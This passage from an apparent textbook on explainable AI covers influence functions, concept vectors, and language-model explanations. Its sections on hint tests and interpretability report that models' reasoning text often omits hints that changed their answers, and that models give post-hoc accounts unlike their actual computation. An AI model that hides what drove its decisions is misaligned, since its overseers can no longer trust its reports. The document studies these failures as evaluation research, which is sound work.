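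In the test, seven radiology residents and a medical student saw the four examples with heat maps and a heat map of the new X-ray, then predicted the AI's answer. They were right in 6 of 8 cases on average. The AI was wrong in half of the cases, so someone who always gave the true diagnosis would have predicted its answer correctly in only 4.

This is weak evidence that the examples helped, because nobody made predictions without them. The heat map was also a strong clue, since it showed the AI's pixel-by-pixel estimates of the probability of a collapsed lung, and the AI calculated its answer from those estimates. In DARPA's slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek stresses that the radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers better than they diagnosed the condition, but the heat map alone might account for that.

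A later part of the experiment did compare decisions made with the examples and heat maps to decisions made with only the new X-ray's heat map. Participants saw the AI's answer and decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. They certified it more often when its answer was right, but the examples made no reliable difference. With eight participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

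### Influence functions

None of these examples need have affected the prediction. A developer who suspects that a few bad records are responsible for it wants to know what would happen without them. The direct test is to remove a record and train the model again, which is too expensive to repeat for every record in a large dataset. *Influence functions*, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

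change in output ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training cases, z is the case to remove and L is the error that training minimises. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the error on z changes with the parameters. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average error curves around the trained values, and the formula multiplies by its inverse H⁻¹ to estimate how far the parameters would move if z were removed. The gradient ∇f(x) converts this movement into a change in the output for x.

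The lender has records of 12 borrowers with both high debt and a missed payment, 9 of whom defaulted. A very simple model predicts default for such borrowers using one parameter, their average default rate of 75%. If L is half the squared error, both H and ∇f are 1. For a borrower who defaulted, ∇L is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so removing that borrower changes the prediction by an estimated −0.25/12, or about −2.1 percentage points. Actually removing the borrower gives 8/11, a fall of 2.3 points. A developer who learned that one record mattered this much might doubt the extra −30 in the lender's formula.

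The estimate assumes that training ended at a single best solution and that removing one case moves it only slightly. Deep networks violate the first assumption, since retraining them from another random start can change the outputs more than removing a case would. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in 2020 that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the estimates instead show roughly how the output would change if training continued from the current parameters without the case, and with a penalty for moving far away. That is still useful for debugging the existing model, but it doesn't show how a model retrained from scratch without the case would behave.

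H has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters, so large models need approximations. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used one in 2023 on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In small models, the most influential training passages often shared words with the output, whereas in the largest models they more often shared its theme. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested influence functions on tasks where they knew which training data was relevant, and found that the functions performed poorly in most settings.

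In 2024, Chang and colleagues compared an influence method with ordinary text search on a model with 8 billion parameters. Text search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but the influence method was better at finding passages that changed the model's prediction. Developers can use influence scores to list suspect training data, then check the list by removing or adding some of that data and retraining a smaller model.

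### Concept activation vectors

Doctors and loan officers don't think in pixels or training records. They may want to know whether a prediction depends on a *concept*, such as bone spurs in an X-ray or stripes in a photograph. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced a way to test this in a network that nobody had designed around concepts. To find out whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", a developer would:

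1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the outputs of the neurons in one layer.
3. Fit a linear model that separates the two sets of recordings. The direction from "random" to "striped" is the *concept activation vector*, v.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether a small step along v in that layer would raise the score for "zebra".
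5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it would.
6. Repeat with other random pictures, and discard the result if it is no different from what random vectors give.

In symbols, step 4 checks whether ∇h · v is greater than 0, where h gives the zebra score as a function of the layer's outputs. A share of 90% means a small step along v raises the score for nine in ten zebra photographs, not that stripes account for 90% of the score.

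The method assumes that the concept corresponds to a direction in the layer and that the chosen pictures share nothing else. If most of the striped pictures show animals on grass, v may partly represent grass. In 2023, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations from several concept methods changed with the pictures used to define or test the concepts. They also found that participants struggled with explanations that used many concepts, and recommended using at most 32.

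Kim and colleagues tested their concept vectors against a known answer by writing captions into photographs, some of them wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them, and the concept scores matched those measurements. When 50 people used heat maps to judge whether the picture or the caption had mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

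### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A *concept bottleneck model* is trained to predict named concepts from the input, then use only those predictions to produce the output. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built one in 2020 that graded arthritis from knee X-rays by first predicting signs such as bone spurs. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network. A doctor who disagreed about the bone spurs could correct that prediction and see the new grade, and such corrections made the model more accurate. The drawback is that someone has to choose the concepts and label them in the training data.

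The explanation is faithful only if the concept predictions contain no information beyond the concepts, and they often contain more. For example, the first part of a lender's model might read bank statements and predict "high debt" and "missed payment", which the second part uses to decide on the loan. The first part normally passes on probabilities rather than a yes or no, so it could give 0.91 for high debt to indebted applicants who donate to a church and 0.93 to those who don't. The second part could then treat the two groups differently, although religion isn't among the named concepts and the law forbids the lender to consider it. Researchers call this *leakage*. Training both parts together encourages it whenever the extra information improves the model's final predictions.

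Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on pictures that showed neither digit. Knowing that a digit is neither 4 nor 5 doesn't help determine whether it is odd or even, yet the model did clearly better than guessing.

Leakage also undermines corrections. If an officer changes 0.91 to 0 because the applicant has no debts, the hidden information also disappears, and the output may change for a reason nobody can see. In 2025 Parisini and colleagues proposed two measures of leakage and found that they strongly predicted how models behave when people correct their concepts. Developers can prevent much of the leakage by passing on only 0 or 1, but this may make the model less accurate. The lender could also test for leakage by removing the donations from some bank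 statements and checking whether any decision changes while both concepts stay the same.

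## Explanations of language models

A lender that doesn't want to choose concepts in advance could give the whole application to a *language model*, a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text. The model writes by repeating this prediction, and it can write explanations the same way. If a loan officer asks why it recommended refusing a loan, it will produce a paragraph about debts and missed payments within seconds.

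Language models learn from many explanations written by people, so the explanations they write will probably be plausible whether or not they are faithful. Developers may become suspicious of a strange heat map but seldom of a fluent explanation, so somebody has to test whether the explanation is true.

Explanations of language models come from three sources. People can ask the model to explain its answer afterward. They can also read the *reasoning text*, or chain of thought, that many models write before they answer. Researchers can study the model's *activations*, the numbers its neurons produce while it runs, and describe what they represent.

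### Testing reasoning text with hints

Language models often give better answers when they write out their reasoning first. A model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm might first write that the third side is 13 cm, and then that the total is 30 cm. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the 13 can help produce the 30. But the answer can also be affected by things that don't appear in the text.

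Researchers usually look for such omissions by planting a hint. The lender could run the test like this:

1. Give the model an application and record its decision.
2. Give it the same application with a note that the branch manager favours a refusal.
3. Keep only the cases in which the note turned an approval into a refusal.
4. Count how often the reasoning text in those cases mentions the note.

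If the note changes 40 decisions and the text mentions it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%. In the other 30 cases, the text gives reasons for a refusal but leaves out the fact that changed the outcome.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The reasoning text never mentioned position, and neither did Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers when they explained their choice of stockings.

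Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write much longer reasoning text. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. Later that year, Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint and got lower rates, which Barez and colleagues report as about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

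Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 newer and older reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and also depended on the hint:

| What the hint tells the model | Cases in which the reasoning text acknowledges it |
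|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the test by Chen, Benton and colleagues. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as a mention and possible updates to the model. Two methods of judging the same texts gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. A lender could use such a test to compare two models, but shouldn't base a pass mark on percentages from someone else's test.

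Final answers mention the hint much less often than the reasoning texts do. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, the reasoning text mentioned the hint and the answer didn't. An applicant who receives only the final answer would therefore often miss an influence that the lender could find in the reasoning text in its own files.

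Omissions also occur without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models given ordinary questions sometimes justify answers that actually come from a systematic bias, and sometimes take plainly illogical shortcuts.

### Whether reasoning text is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text alone is not enough to make a model interpretable. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret models. They consider reasoning text faithful only if its reasoning is sound, it contains steps that the answer depends on, and it includes all the relevant causes.

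A language model's written reasoning can at best describe part of how it reached its answer, because the model processes information along many paths at once, while a text presents one step after another. If somebody deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a text about the square root of 144, the model may still answer 12, because it can get there another way. The text may also contain an error that the answer doesn't. For example, a model may write that a triangle's third side is 16 cm, then use 13 cm in the sum without mentioning the change.

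In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that a text that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They took texts that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. In many of their experiments, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those texts had contributed to the answers even though they omitted the hint.

They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, "old text" the reasoning written without the hint, and "new text" the reasoning written with it:

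direct effect = p(hint, old text) − p(no hint, old text)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new text) − p(no hint, old text)

Suppose the lender's model refuses an application with a probability of 20%. Adding the manager's note but keeping the text the model wrote without it raises the probability to 35%, a direct effect of 15 points. Leaving out the note but using the text the model wrote with it raises the probability from 20% to 60%, an indirect effect of 40 points. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects for a hint from a professor in all three of their small models and on all three sets of questions, even though the texts written with the hint didn't mention the professor.

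Reasoning text often affects a model's answer, but it can still omit what a loan applicant needs to know. The manager's note may have led the model to write more harshly about the applicant's debt, and the harsher text may have led to the refusal, yet the applicant still doesn't learn about the note. If a neighbour with the same record got a loan because no manager had commented, the omitted note explains why the applicant was refused and the neighbour wasn't.

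Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try up to 16 times. One model then mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases, though the other two small models stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly helped these models when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares. The improvement is useful to a developer, who can generate 16 texts and compare them, but not to an applicant who gets only one letter, as is normally the case.

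Barez and colleagues are right that nobody should treat reasoning text as a full account of a decision, but it is still useful evidence when it contains something surprising. If the text mentions the manager's note, the lender can rerun the decision without the note and see whether the result changes. The lender learns very little about whether the note mattered when the text leaves it out.

### Asking the model afterwards

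The officer could ask the model whether the note affected its decision. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested 11 models on more than 9,000 cases and found that the models rarely mentioned hints unprompted but usually acknowledged them when asked. Asking only helps an officer who already suspects the note, however. Models instructed to report every hint also reported hints that weren't there.

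MYCIN could answer such questions by printing its record of the rules it had used, whereas a language model generates more text. The training that made its first explanation plausible will also make the second one plausible, so researchers need evidence other than the model's explanations to find out whether either is true.

### Features and attribution graphs

Some of that evidence comes from *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out the computations inside a network. Its researchers use "feature" to mean a pattern in the activations that represents something, such as Texas or a rhyme with "rabbit", whereas the rest of machine learning uses the word for a fact in the input.

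A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that looks for these patterns. It approximates the activations h at one point in the model as a sum of a few learned patterns d1, d2 and so on, each with a strength f that is zero or more:

h ≈ f1d1 + f2d2 + …

In a common version, training minimises

‖h − (f1d1 + f2d2 + …)‖² + λ × (f1 + f2 + …)

The first part penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The formula doesn't require the patterns to mean anything to people, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A person or another model has to label each pattern from the passages in which it is strongest. A label can fit those passages and still be wrong, for example if a pattern labelled "debt" really responds to the word "bank".

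An *attribution graph* shows which features contributed to which others as a model produced an answer. To draw one, researchers train a substitute for the model whose parts are easier for people to interpret. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

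That intervention matters because the graph describes the substitute model, which might work differently from the original. Šekrst and Geld note that the researchers measured the effect in the original model's output, so a wrong graph would tend to predict changes that don't happen. The check isn't fully independent, since the features the researchers changed still came from the substitute.

Anthropic also used the method to see how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

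Graphs can also show when a model's written reasoning is made up. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

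The method is too slow for checking loan decisions. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human work to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The graph also captured only a fraction of the computation, so an officer who found no religious feature in it couldn't conclude that religion had no effect on a refusal.

### Translating activations into words

Researchers have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. These descriptions may come from the describing model's own training, or from inferences about the input text, rather than from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods for this problem. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a model that saw only the input text did about as well as the models that read activations.

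In one experiment, a model learned facts about invented people. Translators that had never learned those facts couldn't recover any of them from the model's activations. In the reverse experiment, only the translators had learned the facts. A faithful translation would have contained none of them, but the translators supplied correct ones in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the method and the kind of fact.

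Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method with a built-in check. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. They train the copies together to make the result as close as possible to the original, and score it by

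1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A perfect result scores 1. The translators for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score doesn't prove that the text is true. If the first copy always wrote "no steady job" when the activation represented high debt and a missed payment, the second copy could learn what the phrase stood for and rebuild the activation perfectly. Šekrst and Geld make the general point by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't require truth or even readable English. They start training with summaries written by Claude and penalise the translator for drifting from that style. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) objects that users nevertheless treat the score as the main test of such explanations.

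Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran other checks. Paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the texts probably did not rely on a private code between the two copies. They also compared claims about the input with the input itself and found many false details. For a passage on Korean history, the translator named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

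The most informative check is to edit the text and see what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the translation of its activation into text suggested that it would end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the translation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The line then ended with "mouse" or a word that rhymes with it about half of the time. This is evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme, but a single success doesn't show that the other claims in the text are true.

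A second method can also confirm a translation. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translation suggested that Claude had used an answer worked out before the tool ran, and an attribution graph supported this.

More training doesn't necessarily make translations more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that translations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained unsupported details. Chen limited this problem by training on the range of activations that would fit a text instead of a single one. The tests in Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) included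 whether translations reveal that a hint had misled a model. Every result improved early in training, but some got worse when training continued.

For now, a developer should treat a translation as a lead to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly advises reading the texts for themes and confirming findings by other means.

### How the founding definitions apply

MYCIN's developers wanted explanations taken from the program's own record. An account given after the answer doesn't meet that standard, as the example of adding 36 and 59 shows. Reasoning text comes closer because the model uses it to write what follows, but it can omit the hint that decided the answer, whereas MYCIN's record included every rule behind a conclusion. An attribution graph comes closest, though it records only part of the computation in a substitute for the model.

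None of the three sources makes a language model transparent in Lipton's strictest sense, because nobody can work through the model's calculations by hand. Labelled features are a step towards decomposability, where every part has a meaning, but the labels are uncertain and cover only some of the computation. Accounts given afterwards and translated activations are post-hoc explanations, and Lipton's warning about a model trained to imitate human explanations applies to both.

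The story about carrying the 1 satisfies the definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, because almost any audience can follow it, but not Bohlender and Köhl's, which requires true information.

DARPA's definition depends on what explanations do for the people who use a system. A loan officer might catch more bad recommendations after reading the model's reasoning text, or might accept more of them because the text is well written. Hint tests can't show which of these happens, because they don't include loan officers.

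## Whether explanations lead to well-placed trust

An explanation might help a loan officer spot an AI's bad advice, or it might make that advice more convincing. Researchers test this by giving people an AI's advice with and without explanations, and counting how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. Many of these experiments have found that people who see explanations follow the advice more often in both cases.

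### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is behaviour. An officer relies on the lender's system by following its recommendation, whether because they trust it or because the queue is long. *Confidence* can mean how sure people are of their own answers, or a model's estimate of the probability that its output is right.

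Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust requires risk. A loan officer who accepts a wrong score may lend to somebody who defaults, and can be said to trust the score only if aware of that possibility. Asking volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore reveals very little about trust.

They also argue that people trust a system to do something in particular. They call this a contract. A system is *trustworthy* with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. People can trust the lender's formula to treat two identical applications the same way, but perhaps not to predict defaults after a recession.

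Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose an officer trusts the scores because the screen looks professional. The officer would trust them just as much if the lender secretly replaced the formula with random numbers, so the trust is unwarranted. It is unwarranted even while the formula is good, although it then does no harm. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can match a system's trustworthiness without being caused by it.

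Lipton found several meanings of "trust" in papers that cite it as a reason for interpretability. If it means confidence that a model performs well, accuracy figures are enough, without anyone understanding the model. It can also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, even if the understanding has no use. A third meaning is confidence that the model will serve people's real goals. For example, the police might trust a model to forecast crime accurately but not to account for racial bias in the data it learned from.

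The last meaning of trust is being comfortable with handing control to a model. This depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails only where people would fail too, they lose nothing by leaving the decisions to it. If it fails on cases that people find easy, somebody should keep checking its decisions.

That checking works only if people rely on the model selectively. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), *appropriate reliance* occurs when someone who was wrong at first follows correct advice, or someone who was right at first ignores incorrect advice. Many experiments don't record people's first answers and only count how often people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is *over-reliance*, and rejecting correct advice is *under-reliance*.

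### From explanation to appropriate reliance

DARPA wanted explanations to help users trust AI "appropriately". The reasoning behind that hope goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation shows the user how the AI arrived at its advice.
2. The user can tell good reasoning from bad.
3. The user takes the trouble to check the reasoning, and follows the advice only if it is good.
4. Advice based on good reasoning is right more often than advice based on bad reasoning.
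5. Therefore, explanations lead users to accept more right advice and less wrong advice.

Any of the premises can fail. The first fails if the explanation is unfaithful, as a language model's often is. The second holds only for people who know the subject. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a lay person may understand every branch of a small decision tree without knowing whether an expert would reason that way. That person needs another basis for trust, such as the model's record on past cases.

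The fourth premise is usually true but has exceptions. For example, if a missed payment on file is a clerical error, the lender's formula may work correctly but on false data. The explanation can still help, because an officer who sees that the missed payment affected the decision may think to check it.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a weak correlation between explainability and trust, about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Even a stronger correlation would not have shown that the systems deserved the extra trust. People sometimes leave this out when they shorten the argument to "explanations increase trust, so systems should have them".

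### A worked example

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Its users accept 80% of its correct advice and 50% of its wrong advice. They get 64 cases right by accepting correct advice and another 10 by rejecting wrong advice, since the opposite of a wrong yes-or-no answer is correct. Together, the users and the AI score 74%, which is lower than the 80% the AI would have scored alone.

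Now suppose the developer adds explanations. If they make users 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, the team gains 8 cases in which the AI is right and loses 2 in which it is wrong. It scores 80%, no better than the AI alone. If the explanations instead help users tell right advice from wrong, the team can do better than the AI:

| Explanations | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Team score |
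|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 64 + 10 = 74% |
| Make all advice more convincing | 90% | 60% | 72 + 8 = 80% |
| Help users tell right from wrong | 90% | 30% | 72 + 14 = 86% |

In general, if p is the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice that users accept, and w the share of wrong advice that they accept,

team score = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

People working with an AI outperform the AI alone only if they reject more wrong answers than right ones. If the AI gives 80 right answers for every 20 wrong ones, they must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

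By the same formula, raising both acceptance rates by 10 points changes the score by 10 × (2p − 1) points, so this increase in trust helps only if the AI is right more than half the time. The score rises by 6 points if the AI is right 80% of the time, but falls by 2 points if it is right 40% of the time. Higher scores with explanations may therefore mean only that the AI was usually right and people accepted more of its advice.

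### Experiments with language models

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting detail, links to sources, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the paragraphs for both right and wrong answers, so people could not tell from the style which answers were right.

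The last two columns below show the results of applying the formula to the acceptance rates. The first is for a model that is right half of the time, as in the experiment, and the second is for one that is right 80% of the time, assuming that people would accept its answers at the same rates.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score if the model is right 50% of the time | Score if it is right 80% of the time |
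|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers, including the wrong ones, and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. When the model's answer was wrong and had no sources, an explanation cut the share of people who would have asked a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

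People accepted wrong answers so readily because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. With easier questions, the explanations might have exposed more mistakes. Even with these hard questions, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those less. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, then gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half.

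*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in an experiment using 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the model had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it had got wrong.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanation interfaces, including one that people could question in conversation. The interfaces increased over-reliance, which the researchers attribute partly to people trusting the system more and finding the explanations useful. The researchers also tested how well people understood the features, and this understanding had a more favourable relationship with appropriate reliance. This fits the second premise of the argument, since people judge advice using knowledge rather than the feeling of having it.

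### What meta-analyses add

The largest meta-analysis on this subject, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, combines the results of experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples. The results are given in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

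People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53). But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The improvement over people working alone was larger when the AI explained its output. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways.

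That finding doesn't show that explanations improve people's judgement. If the AI is better than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will raise their scores, as in the second row of the worked example. To show that people had become more selective, the paper would have to find that explanations improved the joint performance of person and AI relative to the better of the two alone, and it reports no such effect.

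*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. It also found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. Combinations outperformed both when the people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

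In one of those studies, for example, the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these averages are too pessimistic. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis had conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, people can't find out when the AI tends to be wrong. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g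 = −0.31). When people also had feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the range of plausible values still included zero.

None of the 74 papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so something else may account for the difference. The lender would also struggle to provide such feedback on applicants it refuses. It could train its officers on old loans with known outcomes, but these would cover only approved applicants.

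### Explanations compared with a confidence score

In most early experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so explanations could raise the team's score just by making people accept its answers more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the exam questions.

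On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw highlights for the AI's answer, produced by LIME, scored 88%, which was not significantly different. Highlighting phrases chosen by one of the researchers worked no better than LIME's highlights. In the other two tasks, explanations also didn't significantly improve on showing the confidence score.

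Explaining the AI's answers had opposite effects that the overall scores did not show. On the beer reviews and exam questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people did better with explanations when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes there were easy for people to spot.

These participants learned after every answer whether they were right. The experiment is therefore evidence against a simple reading of Berger and colleagues' result, that explanations start to work once people get feedback.

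The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues support the same conclusion, since people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its largest mistakes. The researchers found the same result when they scaled the prices down to typical US levels, so it was not specific to New York prices.

### What DARPA's studies found

DARPA's programme tested explanations on about 12,700 people. According to Turek, some 10,800 of them worked through a study on their own, for example online, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Turek lists these lessons:

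- People prefer AI systems that explain their decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and especially in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.
- Measurements can change over time.
- Being able to give the AI advice increases users' trust well beyond what explanations achieve.

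The third lesson seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations often hurt when the AI was wrong. Turek's slides give no figures for the lesson, so it is hard to weigh against experiments that do. The two findings may also concern different tasks. Several of DARPA's teams asked people to predict what an AI would do, and an explanation could help with that without helping anyone decide whether to accept the AI's advice. The first and last lessons concern preference and trust, which don't show that people made better decisions.

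Individual studies were less encouraging than the list. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes a study in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game and tried to predict its next move at 14 points. One group saw heat maps of what the AI was attending to, another saw bars showing the rewards it expected, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both wrote significantly better descriptions of how the AI worked than the group that saw neither. In all four groups, success at predicting moves varied widely from one decision to the next, with no sign that anyone improved with practice.

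### Why people accept wrong advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that the faulty premise is the third, that people take the trouble to check an explanation. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, which people avoid because it takes effort. People form a general impression of how competent the AI is instead of examining each explanation. An explanation can improve that impression whatever it contains.

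Kim and colleagues add that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and that developers train language models partly on such preferences. A model can therefore learn to write text that people find convincing. Readers also can't spot some mistakes unless they know the subject.

The way the advice is presented can also be a cause. If people see the AI's answer before they have thought about the case, they can end up using it as the starting point for their own. Too much detail can also distract them, as it seems to have done in the apartment-price experiments.

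Accepting all of the AI's advice isn't always a failure, though. In the worked example, a user who does this scores 80%, while one who tries to be selective and does it badly scores 74%. Each time the first user accepts wrong advice, it counts as over-reliance, but the policy is sensible for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong. It becomes a problem when people could have caught the error, or when an institution counts on them to do so.

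### Asking people to decide first

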